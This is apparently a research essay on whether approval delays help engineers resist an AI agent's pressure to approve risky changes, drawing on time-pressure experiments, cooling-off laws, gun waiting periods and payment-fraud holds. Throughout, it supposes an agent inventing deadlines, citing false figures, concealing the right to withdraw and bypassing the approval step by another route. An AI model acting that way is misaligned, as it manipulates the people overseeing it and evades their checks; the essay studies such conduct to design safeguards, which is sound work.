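The second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* is a reason not to read too much into the first. Its 479 participants did the same kind of task, but this time they had some information that the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest. Another had about 18 seconds for every case, and a third had 10 or 25 seconds at random.

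The important cases were those in which the AI was unsure and wrong. The group given 25 seconds for these got 37.5% right, compared with 36.4% for the group given 18 seconds and 36.2% for the group given random times. If the gain from the first experiment had carried over, the seven extra seconds should have added about seven points, not one. Another group, which had the same times as the first group and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low, got 43.8% right. Since nobody saw the confidence rating without the matching time allocation, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

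Participants who also had 25 seconds but never saw the AI's prediction got 61.8% of those cases right. Seeing wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy far more than any of these time allocations raised it.

Selective delays also had an unexpected drawback. Participants who got extra time only for the low-confidence cases, without knowing why, agreed with the AI less often in the high-confidence cases (84%, versus about 88% in the comparison groups). The researchers suspect that the pattern of long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

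The drift-diffusion model can represent a delay that achieves nothing. If a request contains nothing that distinguishes a safe change from a dangerous one, the drift rate v is zero. Accuracy stays at 50% at every bound, while the mean decision time grows with the square of the bound. An engineer who demands three times as much evidence therefore takes nine times as long on average and is just as likely to be wrong.

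Some experts, however, need very little time. In the model, an expert extracts more from the same evidence and so has a higher drift rate. An expert with v at 2 and a bound of only 1 decides correctly in 98% of cases and takes about half a unit of time. The person with v at 0.5 is less accurate even with a bound of 3, and takes more than ten times as long.

The pathologists come fairly close to this description. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without a time limit and 15.3 points with the ten-second countdown. They routinely make quick visual estimates in their work, and most had more than 15 years of experience. The more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both on the value of intuition that comes from years of practice and on the warning that heuristics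 and biases often shape expert intuition too.

An engineer who has reviewed hundreds of database changes, and has seen which ones caused trouble, may recognise a dangerous one in seconds. Making her wait thirty minutes before every routine change would mostly waste time. Her quick judgment is less trustworthy when the change is unlike those she has seen, or when the agent's description makes a dangerous change look familiar.

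Time pressure can even sharpen some of the thinking behind a decision. In *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they made repeated risky choices. Both the recordings and the choices indicated that people under time pressure put more effort into computing the value of their options. But the task rewarded quick comparison of options, whereas the engineer often needs information that isn't in front of her.

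Longer deliberation may also make people more sceptical of good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject the AI's answer when it was right. Approvers who behaved the same way would block more harmful changes but also more good ones. However, the participants chose how long to take and may have spent longer on cases where they already distrusted the AI, so an enforced delay might not have the same effect. Higher stakes did not reliably make participants more careful, and those with more at stake tended, if anything, to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong.

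## What waiting alone changes

In most of the experiments on time pressure, people with more time could keep working on the problem. An engineer who has to wait 30 minutes before approving an agent's action may instead turn to something else and learn nothing new. Her decision could still change, because she may feel less alarmed or find the agent's arguments less persuasive.

### Hot and cold states

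The economist George Loewenstein distinguishes "hot" states, such as fear, anger or pain, from calm, "cold" ones. He argues that people in one state misjudge how they would act in the other, which he calls the hot-cold empathy gap. A calm person underestimates how much fear would affect her choices, while a frightened person underestimates how much fear is affecting her judgment and expects to keep wanting what she wants now.

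This is an argument for delays that the approver can't skip. If the engineer can decide when to pause, she will see the least need to when she is most alarmed, because the urgency will seem to come from the situation and not from her own state. But the argument only holds if feelings fade within a practical delay and decisions change once those feelings have faded.

### Anger over an unfair offer

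Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, say 10 euros, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers even though this costs them money, and anger seems to be part of the reason.

Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that people accepted low offers far more often after a delay of about ten minutes. All 168 students filled in a questionnaire, but half of the responders answered the offer before it and half after it. Acceptance rose from 0% to 66% for 1-euro offers and from 16% to 75% for 2-euro offers. The questionnaire's topic (favourite colours, reasoning puzzles or social justice) made no significant difference. These effects are huge, but each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers.

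A larger experiment with a longer delay found a much smaller effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) recruited 1,250 people online and let proposers offer either an even split or 2 units out of 10. Responders answered at once, and only then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. One group played for cash and the other, to make the stakes feel higher, played for tickets in a lottery with 500-euro prizes.

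| Low offers | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery (112 people) | 27.7% | 20.5% | 11 | 3 |
| Cash (94 people) | 42.6% | 39.4% | 9 | 6 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high. They base this conclusion on very few people. The change in the lottery group is significant on their one-sided test (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

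It's also unclear whether fading anger explains the changes. Neither experiment measured anger before and after the delay. In the larger one, people with low offers still reported more anger than people with even splits when they made their final decision. Nine of the 11 lottery players who switched to accepting said something like "two lottery tickets are better than none". They may still have been angry but given their anger less weight.

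Whether a delay makes people more or less likely to agree depends on their first emotional response. In the ultimatum game that response is to refuse, so a delay makes people agree more often. The alarmed engineer's is to approve, so a delay should make her refuse more often. But if the agent's pushy tone has annoyed her, a delay might make her more willing to approve by easing her annoyance, which can be a useful warning. Neither experiment tested fear or an invented deadline.

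### Thinking about the choice

A delay can also help when people learn nothing new, because they think about the decision while they wait. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) found that people make less short-sighted choices when they have to wait between seeing their options and choosing.

In the first experiment, 122 online workers counted zeros in large tables, a dull task that took about a minute per table. They could do up to 40 tables in the first working hour or put some off until the second, which usually meant more work in total (for example, 60 tables later instead of 40 now). Those who chose immediately scheduled an average of 30.4 tables for the first hour. Those who saw the options and then waited an hour before choosing scheduled about five more. The share of choices that put all the work in the first hour was 46% without the wait and 73% with it.

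Another group also waited an hour but saw the options only afterwards, and its choices were not significantly different from those of people who chose immediately. Waiting alone seems to have had no effect. This suggests that an approver's delay should start when she sees the request. If the software holds the request back for thirty minutes and then shows it to her with an active "approve" button, the delay has no benefit.

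Imas and colleagues repeated the one-hour wait in a laboratory with 72 people, who couldn't use their phones or talk to each other, and found an increase of 14%, compared with 17% online. The online result therefore probably didn't come from people asking others for advice. Participants who had waited did about as well as those who hadn't on a test of reflective thinking that they hadn't seen in advance (2.00 correct answers out of three, against 1.97). The wait apparently made them think about that particular choice without making them more careful in general.

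The third experiment took place at a neighbourhood grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 258 customers received a coupon for flour. The coupon was worth one bag on the first day they could use it and another bag for each day they kept it after that, up to five. When customers could use it immediately, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% when they first had to wait a day. But the customers who could use it immediately were already in the shop, so convenience may explain part of the difference.

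In all three experiments, people had accurate information about their options, and a little thought was enough to see that 40 tables are fewer than 60. An approver might benefit from waiting in the same way, as long as the agent has described the change accurately.

### How long persuasion by an AI lasts

If the engineer believes something false because of the request, the delay helps only if that belief weakens while she waits. Follow-up surveys show that the effects of a conversation with an AI fade slowly, over weeks and months.

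*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) was the first well-known evidence that the effects of AI persuasion can last. In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

Later work measured how much of the persuasion remains. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed up with participants a month after they discussed British political issues with GPT-4o. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on similar experiments about election candidates, reports another one-month follow-up. The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers.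 In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the people whose policy opinions the AI or the humans had tried to change.

| Conversation | Time since | Share of the immediate effect left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on election candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| AI on policy proposals | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Humans on policy proposals | 5–10 months | 5% (no longer detectable) |

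In the last follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the separate fundraising experiment, researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. Persuasion by AI is therefore far from permanent, but an approval delay lasts minutes or hours, perhaps a day, and none of these follow-ups measured the effect that soon. If the effect only shrinks, at least as much must remain after a day as after a month, which is at least about a third. After thirty minutes, nearly all of it probably remains.

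An approver may forget even less than these participants did, because the request is usually still on her screen when she decides. The participants also had months to come across other views, while the engineer who waits without checking anything sees none.

The 2026 follow-up found no sign that the AI's arguments fade faster than a human's, even though the AI delivers them too quickly for people to examine them properly. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. But *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI tutor that corrected misconceptions lost much of its early advantage over a textbook within two months, although both groups still did better than the control group.

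### Alarm and plausible facts

The experiments suggest that a delay should weaken pressure that relies on alarm more than it weakens a false belief supported by plausible details. If the agent writes only that disaster is minutes away and begs the engineer to hurry, much of the message's force may be gone by 14:30. If the agent instead quotes a log, names a table it says is filling up and calculates when payments will stop, false figures are about as convincing at 14:30 as they were at 14:00.

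The AI's persuasive strength also seems to lie in the second kind of message. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that changed one feature of the conspiracy conversations at a time. The AI still persuaded people when the researchers told them that it wanted to change their minds, when its replies were roughly half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments greatly reduced the effect.

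Conversations with an AI can still reduce belief in conspiracy theories when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested them within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman. The AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions, and belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else. By a standardised measure, the effect was less than half the size of those in the 2024 experiments.

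In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

The distinction between alarm and facts is still a prediction, because no experiment here has compared how quickly the two kinds of pressure fade. It comes from comparing experiments on anger about a few euros with experiments on opinions about public policy, and the two sets differ in many other ways.

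An invented deadline uses both kinds of pressure. A delay longer than the deadline also gives her evidence of whether the deadline was real, because after ten minutes payments have either started to fail or they haven't. She has to look at the payments to find out, since the agent may tell her that the deadline has moved.

### Whether waiting entrenches a decision

Waiting could also make a bad decision harder to reverse. An engineer who approves the change at 14:00 and has until 14:30 to withdraw might spend that time going over her reasons for approving it, or feel that backing out would make her look indecisive. *When waiting to choose increases patience* (Dai and Fishbach, 2013) links waiting to how much people value the options, so she might even come to want the change more because she waited for it.

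The larger ultimatum experiment is consistent with this worry. Of the 206 people who received a low offer, 177 (86%) were counted as keeping their answer a day later, though about 7% were counted that way because they never came back. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been reluctant to reverse themselves, in which case the experiment understates what cooling off can do. But many may have had stable opinions. No group gave its first answer after 24 hours, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

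The experiment with the tables of zeros had a better comparison group, which saw the options, chose immediately and then waited an hour before starting work. These people moved only about one extra table into the first hour, compared with five for those who waited before choosing. Most of the benefit was therefore lost when the choice came before the wait. This doesn't show that people became entrenched, because they weren't allowed to change their minds.

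Going over one's reasons may be less harmful than it sounds. The participants in the conspiracy experiments wrote down their theory and the evidence for it before the AI argued against them, and their belief still fell. Rehearsed reasons can evidently give way to good counterevidence. (Everyone did the writing first, so nobody knows whether belief would have fallen further without it.)

There is little evidence that waiting improves a decision, and somewhat better evidence that any benefit is lost if the approver decides early. This favours a waiting period over a hold for improving the approver's own judgment, although a hold also gives other people a chance to object. The waiting period's advantage is easily lost. If the engineer tells the agent at 14:00 that the change looks fine and that she will approve it as soon as the button works, she has already decided, so the waiting period now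 works as a hold.

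## What cooling-off periods in law have achieved

The laboratory experiments on waiting used modest stakes and lasted at most a day or so. Legislators have imposed delays on whole populations, usually to protect people from a salesperson's pressure or their own impulses. Some of these laws let people commit at once and then give them a few days to cancel, while others make them wait before they get what they want.

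A compulsory wait applies to everyone, including people who don't need it, while a right to cancel protects only those who use it. The sale stands unless the buyer realises that she made a mistake, knows that she can cancel, and does so in time.

### Three days to cancel a doorstep sale

Early cooling-off laws addressed a problem much like that of a person pressured to approve an AI agent's action. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, describes the complaints that American legislators and regulators heard in the 1960s and early 1970s. Salespeople would arrive uninvited, often under a false pretext, and stay until the householder signed. The householder couldn't walk out, as a customer in a shop could, or compare prices. Salespeople also invented urgency. In 1970, a federal appeals court upheld findings that an encyclopedia publisher's agents had falsely told people that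 a special offer was available only for a limited time.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972. The rule lets buyers cancel certain sales for a full refund, without giving a reason, until midnight on the third business day after the sale. According to the FTC, it applies to sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, and to sales of $130 or more at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The seller must tell the buyer about this right and provide two copies of a cancellation form. To cancel, the buyer signs one copy and mails it before the deadline. The rule doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone.

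Congress nearly required a waiting period for one kind of contract. In 1968, the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of certain loans secured on a borrower's home at least three days before making the loan. House and Senate negotiators replaced this with a right to cancel within three days after the loan was made. Sovern notes that they didn't explain the change in their report.

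### How rarely buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of them said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of those 155, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that 10% or more of their customers cancelled.

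These are sellers' own estimates, and the sellers who agreed to talk may be more conscientious and have customers with less to regret. But an earlier survey found something similar. In 1981, executives of door-to-door sales companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days, although about a third of the executives didn't know of any cancellations or said that distributors handled them.

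A low cancellation rate could mean that buyers are satisfied. Sovern describes another survey from 1981, which questioned more than 1,400 consumers. None of those who had bought something covered by the rule had used it to cancel, but only 28 were less than very satisfied with their purchase. About 82% said the item arrived after the three days were over, so most buyers had learned little about it by the time they lost the right to cancel. A company that keeps the old version of its database for one day has the same problem if the damage takes a week to show.

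Michigan was one of the first states with a cooling-off law. Its consumer council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in a year, but in only seven of these cases had the buyer asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Since these buyers had complained, satisfaction can't explain why so few asked in time. Some of the others may not have known about the right, or may have discovered the problem too late.

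Embarrassment may also play a part, though only a handful of the dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey said they took no action because they didn't want to offend the salesperson. Sovern suggests further reasons from psychology. People value things more once they feel they own them, and in one experiment about nine in ten people randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other. People also tend to leave things as they are, and to discount evidence that they have made a bad decision. None of the surveys tested these explanations on people deciding whether to cancel.

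A right to cancel may even make people less careful when they first decide. Buyers overestimate how likely they are to cancel later, and a 1969 study of a one-day cooling-off period in Connecticut pointed out that dealers could overcome a customer's reluctance by mentioning the right to cancel. A hold creates the same risk for an approver. If the agent reminds the engineer that she can still withdraw until 14:30, she may approve a change at 14:00 that she would otherwise have refused, and then never return to it.

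Telling people in person about the right to cancel seems to help somewhat. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in person. Sovern recommends that laws require both, and the FTC's rule already does, according to an FTC notice (2015). However, the sellers chose whether to mention it, and those who did may also have made cancelling easier. One seller admitted avoiding the subject because it might prompt people to cancel. An agent trying to make a change has a similar reason not to mention cancelling, so the surrounding software should provide any reminder during a hold.

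### Protection without cancellations

A right to cancel that nobody uses could still protect people if it makes sellers behave better. Sovern says in Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that few cancellations could mean either that sellers are offering better deals or that the rule does no good.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. When the FTC was considering its rule, officials from several states reported that complaints about doorstep selling had fallen sharply after their own laws took effect. But these were impressions, mostly from supporters of the rule, and other witnesses reported little effect. Many companies had also allowed cancellations before the rule existed. Of the 53 executives in the 1981 survey who knew their company's earlier practice, 81% said that customers could already cancel, usually for longer than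 three days.

Deterrence also requires that cancellations cost the seller something. A salesperson who pressures 100 people into buying and loses one sale still has 99, so he has little reason to stop. Sovern suspects that too few buyers cancel to change sellers' behaviour, and this seems the more plausible reading.

Changing what happens when the buyer does nothing can strengthen a cooling-off period. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research at Deakin University in Australia in which people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. In 1970, the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, proposed a model law under which a consumer who agreed to buy something away from the seller's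 premises would owe nothing unless she later confirmed the purchase in writing.

The engineer's hold could follow the same principle. A hold normally has the same weakness as a right to cancel, because the change runs if she does nothing. Requiring her to confirm the change again at 14:30 would prevent it from running if she forgot about it. But she would then get a second prompt for every action, including the harmless ones, and sound changes would wait whenever she was away from her desk.

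### Waits before receiving a handgun

Some of the most detailed evidence on compulsory waits comes from American state handgun laws, which typically make a buyer wait between two and seven days to receive a gun. This delay is usually called a "waiting period", but it comes after the decision to buy, so it is closer to a hold. It differs from a hold in that the buyer has to come back for the gun, so she doesn't get it if she loses interest.

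Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, give three reasons why a waiting period might save lives. Anger or a suicidal impulse may pass before the gun arrives, the opportunity to use the gun may pass, and people with a short-lived reason for wanting a gun may not bother to buy one.

They tested the effect with a method called difference-in-differences, using every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. The method compares the change in deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. If gun deaths fell by 10% in the first group and by 4% in the second, for example, it would credit the law with roughly the 6-point difference. In simplified form, their model is:

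log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as one state always having been more violent. The year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country equally. The waiting-period variable is 1 when a state has a wait and 0 when it doesn't, so β measures how much the death rate differs with a wait. A β of about −0.19 corresponds to 17% fewer deaths.

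That was the result for gun homicides. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, depending on which other factors the model included.

A state that adopts a waiting period may also be tackling violence in other ways, so Luca and colleagues looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that required background checks and a five-day wait from February 1994 until November 1998. The act created new waits in 19 states whose legislatures had not chosen them. Some other states ran instant background checks without a wait, which helps to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the checks. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%, and the estimated reduction in gun suicides was 6%.

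Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched weapons. Some versions of the analysis suggested that some people did switch to other methods of suicide. The suicide result also did not hold when the model allowed each state its own long-term trend. No version could account for everything that changed differently from state to state, such as policing or drug use.

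### Disputes over the size of the effect

Later studies agree more about suicide than about homicide, though their estimates for suicide still vary a good deal. Edwards and colleagues used law changes from 1990 to 2013 and found that delays reduced gun suicides without a matching rise in other suicides, but did not prevent homicides (as described in Medical Xpress, 2018). *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they took effect. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used six decades of county records.

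| Study | Gun suicides | Gun homicides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luca and colleagues | 7–11% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2–7% fewer | No reduction |
| Schell and colleagues | 2% fewer (95% interval: 9% fewer to 6% more) | 1% fewer (13% fewer to 14% more) |
| Hadah and colleagues | 12% fewer | Not covered |

Schell and colleagues' margin of error can't explain the disagreement about homicide, since a 17% reduction lies outside their interval. They estimate a 53% probability that waits reduce gun homicides and a 71% probability that waits reduce gun suicides. Hadah and colleagues cite this study as evidence that waits reduce gun suicides, which overstates a 2% estimate that could easily be zero.

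Their own larger estimate has problems too. They report that the gun suicide rate fell by 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people overall, but by 14.4 among white people. White people are a majority of the American population, so a fall that large among them would have reduced the overall rate by much more than 0.92. In states that repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Repealing a wait for guns is unlikely to cause suicides by other methods, so something else was probably changing in those states. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between the results for adoption and repeal needs further investigation.

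They also found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides, particularly among older adults and white people. This would help in deciding how long a delay should last, but the finding comes from the same data, and states with long waits may differ from states with short ones in other ways.

RAND, a research organisation that regularly reviews studies of gun policy, rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate" in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020). Its last scheduled review (RAND, 2026) drew on 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy, and one of the project's directors said that rigorous research was still lacking in many areas. Waiting periods seem likely to prevent some gun suicides, probably a single-digit percentage, but their effect on homicide is still unclear.

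### Whether buyers change their minds

These studies of waiting periods for guns count deaths, so they don't show how many buyers reconsidered. A wait could save lives even if every buyer eventually collected the gun, because a suicidal crisis may pass before then. Delaying an action that has already been approved helps only if someone stops it or if the danger comes from something temporary, such as a backup that is still running. Otherwise, a change that deletes customers' records does just as much damage half an hour later.

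For this reason, the gun studies are weaker support for approval delays than one might expect from the number of lives involved. They indicate that a short mandatory delay can interrupt an impulse, but they don't show that people who wait become better at telling good requests from bad ones.

Waiting periods for gun purchases seem to work less well where people can easily avoid them. Arnold and Priestley found that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that the effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait. Presumably some people who lived closer crossed the border to buy a gun at once. An agent may also have a quicker route to the same result, such as a second approver whose requests carry no delay, or a tool that can change the database without going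 through the approval step. Because an agent can switch routes more easily than a person can travel to another state, one unprotected route could undo most of the benefit.

### What a compulsory wait costs

More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. The cost is low partly because so few customers use the right. It can also delay buyers, since sellers often hold back the goods until the right has expired. A cancellation window for database changes could cause similar delays if colleagues put off work that depends on a change until it can no longer be undone.

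A compulsory wait burdens everyone, especially people with the most urgent reasons to act. Opponents of handgun waits worry about people who need a gun quickly to protect themselves. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, responds by citing a study of nearly a million first-time buyers in California, where the wait is ten days. The study found no homicides during the wait among the buyers or the people they lived with.

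This is less reassuring than it sounds. At roughly the American average of 5 homicides per 100,000 people a year, a million people would suffer only one or two in ten days. Counting the people they lived with would raise the expected number somewhat, but finding none would still not be very surprising. The figure also leaves out attacks that people survived, and the fear of someone who must wait ten days while a violent former partner looks for her.

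The doorstep rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2011), lets a buyer give up her right to cancel only if she contacted the seller first and needs the goods for a genuine, immediate personal emergency. She must also give the seller a separate, signed and dated statement in her own handwriting describing the emergency. A salesperson therefore can't remove her protection by adding a line to the contract, though he could still tell her what to write.

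An engineer who approves an agent's changes could work under a similar rule. The agent would not be able to declare an emergency itself, and the engineer would have to describe the emergency in her own words. If she could only repeat the agent's claim that payments are about to fail, she would at least see how little she knows about the problem.

### How an approver differs from a buyer

The householder on the doorstep resembles the engineer in one important respect, which is that someone else is trying to persuade her to agree. A handgun buyer usually starts the process herself, and the law guards against her own impulse. Evidence about pressure from another party therefore comes mainly from doorstep sales, where the results are more discouraging than for handguns.

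Neither kind of buyer decides on behalf of an organisation. The FTC's rule covers only goods and services mainly for personal, family or household use, so evaluations of it provide no evidence about people who buy for a company. It is unclear whether this difference makes the engineer more or less likely to withdraw an approval than a householder is to cancel a purchase. The engineer doesn't own the database change and may be less attached to it than a householder is to a new set of encyclopedias, but withdrawing an approval in front of colleagues could be more embarrassing than posting a form to a stranger.

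Her employer also has options that a legislature doesn't. It can have a second engineer review every change on hold, so that the protection no longer depends on the person who has just approved it. Legislators could hardly send an official to confirm every doorstep sale with the buyer.

People rarely buy a roof or a handgun, but the engineer makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so she may come to let her holds run out by reflex. Her employer can't tell from a low withdrawal rate whether this has happened, just as Sovern couldn't tell from the cancellation rate how many buyers regretted their purchase. She may rarely withdraw because most requests are sound. To find out, the company would have to review the changes that ran and count how many she should have stopped.

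## Payment holds against fraudsters who invent urgency

An AI agent that presses a person for approval is in much the same position as a payment fraudster, which makes payment fraud the closest human parallel. The fraudster invents a reason to hurry, needs someone to approve a payment that harms them or their employer, and can keep talking to them while the bank delays it. A doorstep salesperson, by contrast, has usually left by the time the cooling-off period begins.

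Most scams depend on the victim's approval. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. The victim most like the engineer is an employee targeted by "business email compromise", in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or senior manager and persuades the employee to pay the wrong account. Both handle requests as part of their job and spend their employer's money. Singapore's losses to this kind of fraud nearly tripled in a year, to S$57.3 million, while total scam losses fell.

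### From the first call to the payment

Suppose a retired man in Singapore answers a call from someone who claims to work for his bank and asks about a suspicious card payment. When he says he knows nothing about it, the caller passes him to a supposed police officer, who accuses him of money laundering. Fraudsters used roughly this sequence in 94.2% of the government-impersonation cases that the police describe. The "officer" then tells him to move his savings to a "safety account" that day or face arrest. He opens his banking app, adds the account and approves the transfer, perhaps after dismissing a warning.

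The bank can't see the fraudster's call or the invented deadline. It gets its first clue when the customer adds the new payee, and by then the customer believes the story. A waiting period can stop the customer from paying a new payee at once, and a hold can delay an approved transfer while the customer or the bank reconsiders.

A cancellation window would often come too late. Banks try to recall fraudulent transfers, but scammers may already have moved the money through many accounts, as the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) explains. In the first half of 2026, police froze S$97.7 million of scam proceeds, equal to about a quarter of what victims lost in that period.

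### Whether urgency makes people pay

Fraudsters probably set deadlines because they sometimes work, but how much the deadlines add is hard to measure. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 91 people connected with a technical university in Hyderabad, India, 37 of whom had received a suspicious job offer in the past year. Four of the 11 who reported urgency or time pressure paid the scammer, compared with none of the 26 who did not report any (p = 0.005).

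This result is in doubt because a different part of the study reports that 16 of the 37 paid, not four. Four victims disclosed how much they had paid, so the urgency comparison may have counted only them. If the other 12 payers had all faced scams without urgency, the payment rate would have been 46% without urgency and 36% with it, reversing the finding.

Even if its numbers were consistent, the survey couldn't show that urgency caused the payments. Respondents were recalling events from up to a year earlier, and someone who had lost money might remember more pressure than someone who had ignored the offer. Someone who stopped replying early might also never have reached the point where the scammer demanded money quickly. Anagha and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's limits, including the small sample of mostly young, highly educated people. They propose adding friction when urgency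 and a payment request occur together, but present this as an idea to test.

The time-pressure experiments are therefore better evidence than the survey that hurry harms judgment. The survey adds little beyond a reason to study whether this happens in real scams.

### What the rules allow

Britain and Singapore both let banks delay payments that customers have approved, but they differ in how they decide which payments to delay. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, explains the British rules in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The Association of Banks in Singapore describes the Singapore rules in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), and Mothership describes those of DBS, the largest local bank, in *DBS to introduce 12-hour waiting time to increase transfer limits* (2026).

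| | British hold | Singapore hold | DBS waiting period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 30 October 2024 | 15 October 2025 | 7 March 2026 |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | New payee, higher transfer limit or new contact details |
| Longest delay | End of the fourth business day after the order | 24 hours | 12 hours |
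| What happens next | The bank pays or refuses | The payment goes through unless the customer cancels | The customer can use the new payee or limit |

The FCA counts the British limit in business days, so a weekend can make the wait longer than the extra 72 hours often cited, for example in CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The bank must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must make the payment as soon as it has established that it should, so it can't automatically hold every suspicious payment for four days.

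This design makes the British hold a period for investigation. The bank has to tell the payer why it is suspicious, unless the law forbids this or the payer seems to be involved in the fraud. It must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes. The delay doesn't make it easier to refuse a payment. A bank that is still suspicious on the fourth day but has found nothing new needs the same grounds for refusal as before.

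Singapore's hold relies mainly on the customer to stop the payment. The association calls the 24 hours a "cognitive break", during which victims may realise what has happened and cancel. If the man in the example does nothing, his savings go to the fraudster a day later. Banks may also reject such payments, and he would then have to verify the payment with the bank and start again.

The Singapore rule is simple to apply, but it misses most scams. It applies only when more than S$25,000 leaves an account within a day, and 78% of scam cases in the first half of 2026 involved losses of less than S$10,000. The rule targets the few cases in which people lose much of their savings. It also leaves out cash withdrawals, regular payments and bills from recognised organisations.

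Both holds have exceptions. In Britain, any business larger than a micro-enterprise can agree with its bank that the delay power won't apply to its payments, so an employee who receives a false invoice may have no such protection. Customers in Singapore can't opt out, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. They also can't approve payees in advance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining*. But they can have an urgent payment released early by verifying it with the bank at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone. Verification at a cash machine presumably confirms only the customer's identity, which isn't in doubt when a fraudster has tricked the real customer into paying.

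Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026* (2026) confirms that the British power was still in use that year. The Treasury is reviewing the wider law on payment services, and new legislation could follow in 2027 or 2028.

### Losses before and after

British losses fell after the delay power began, but another policy probably contributed more to the fall. Since 7 October 2024, three weeks before the power took effect, British banks have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that losses to these scams through Faster Payments, the main system for instant bank transfers, were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower after that date than in 2023.

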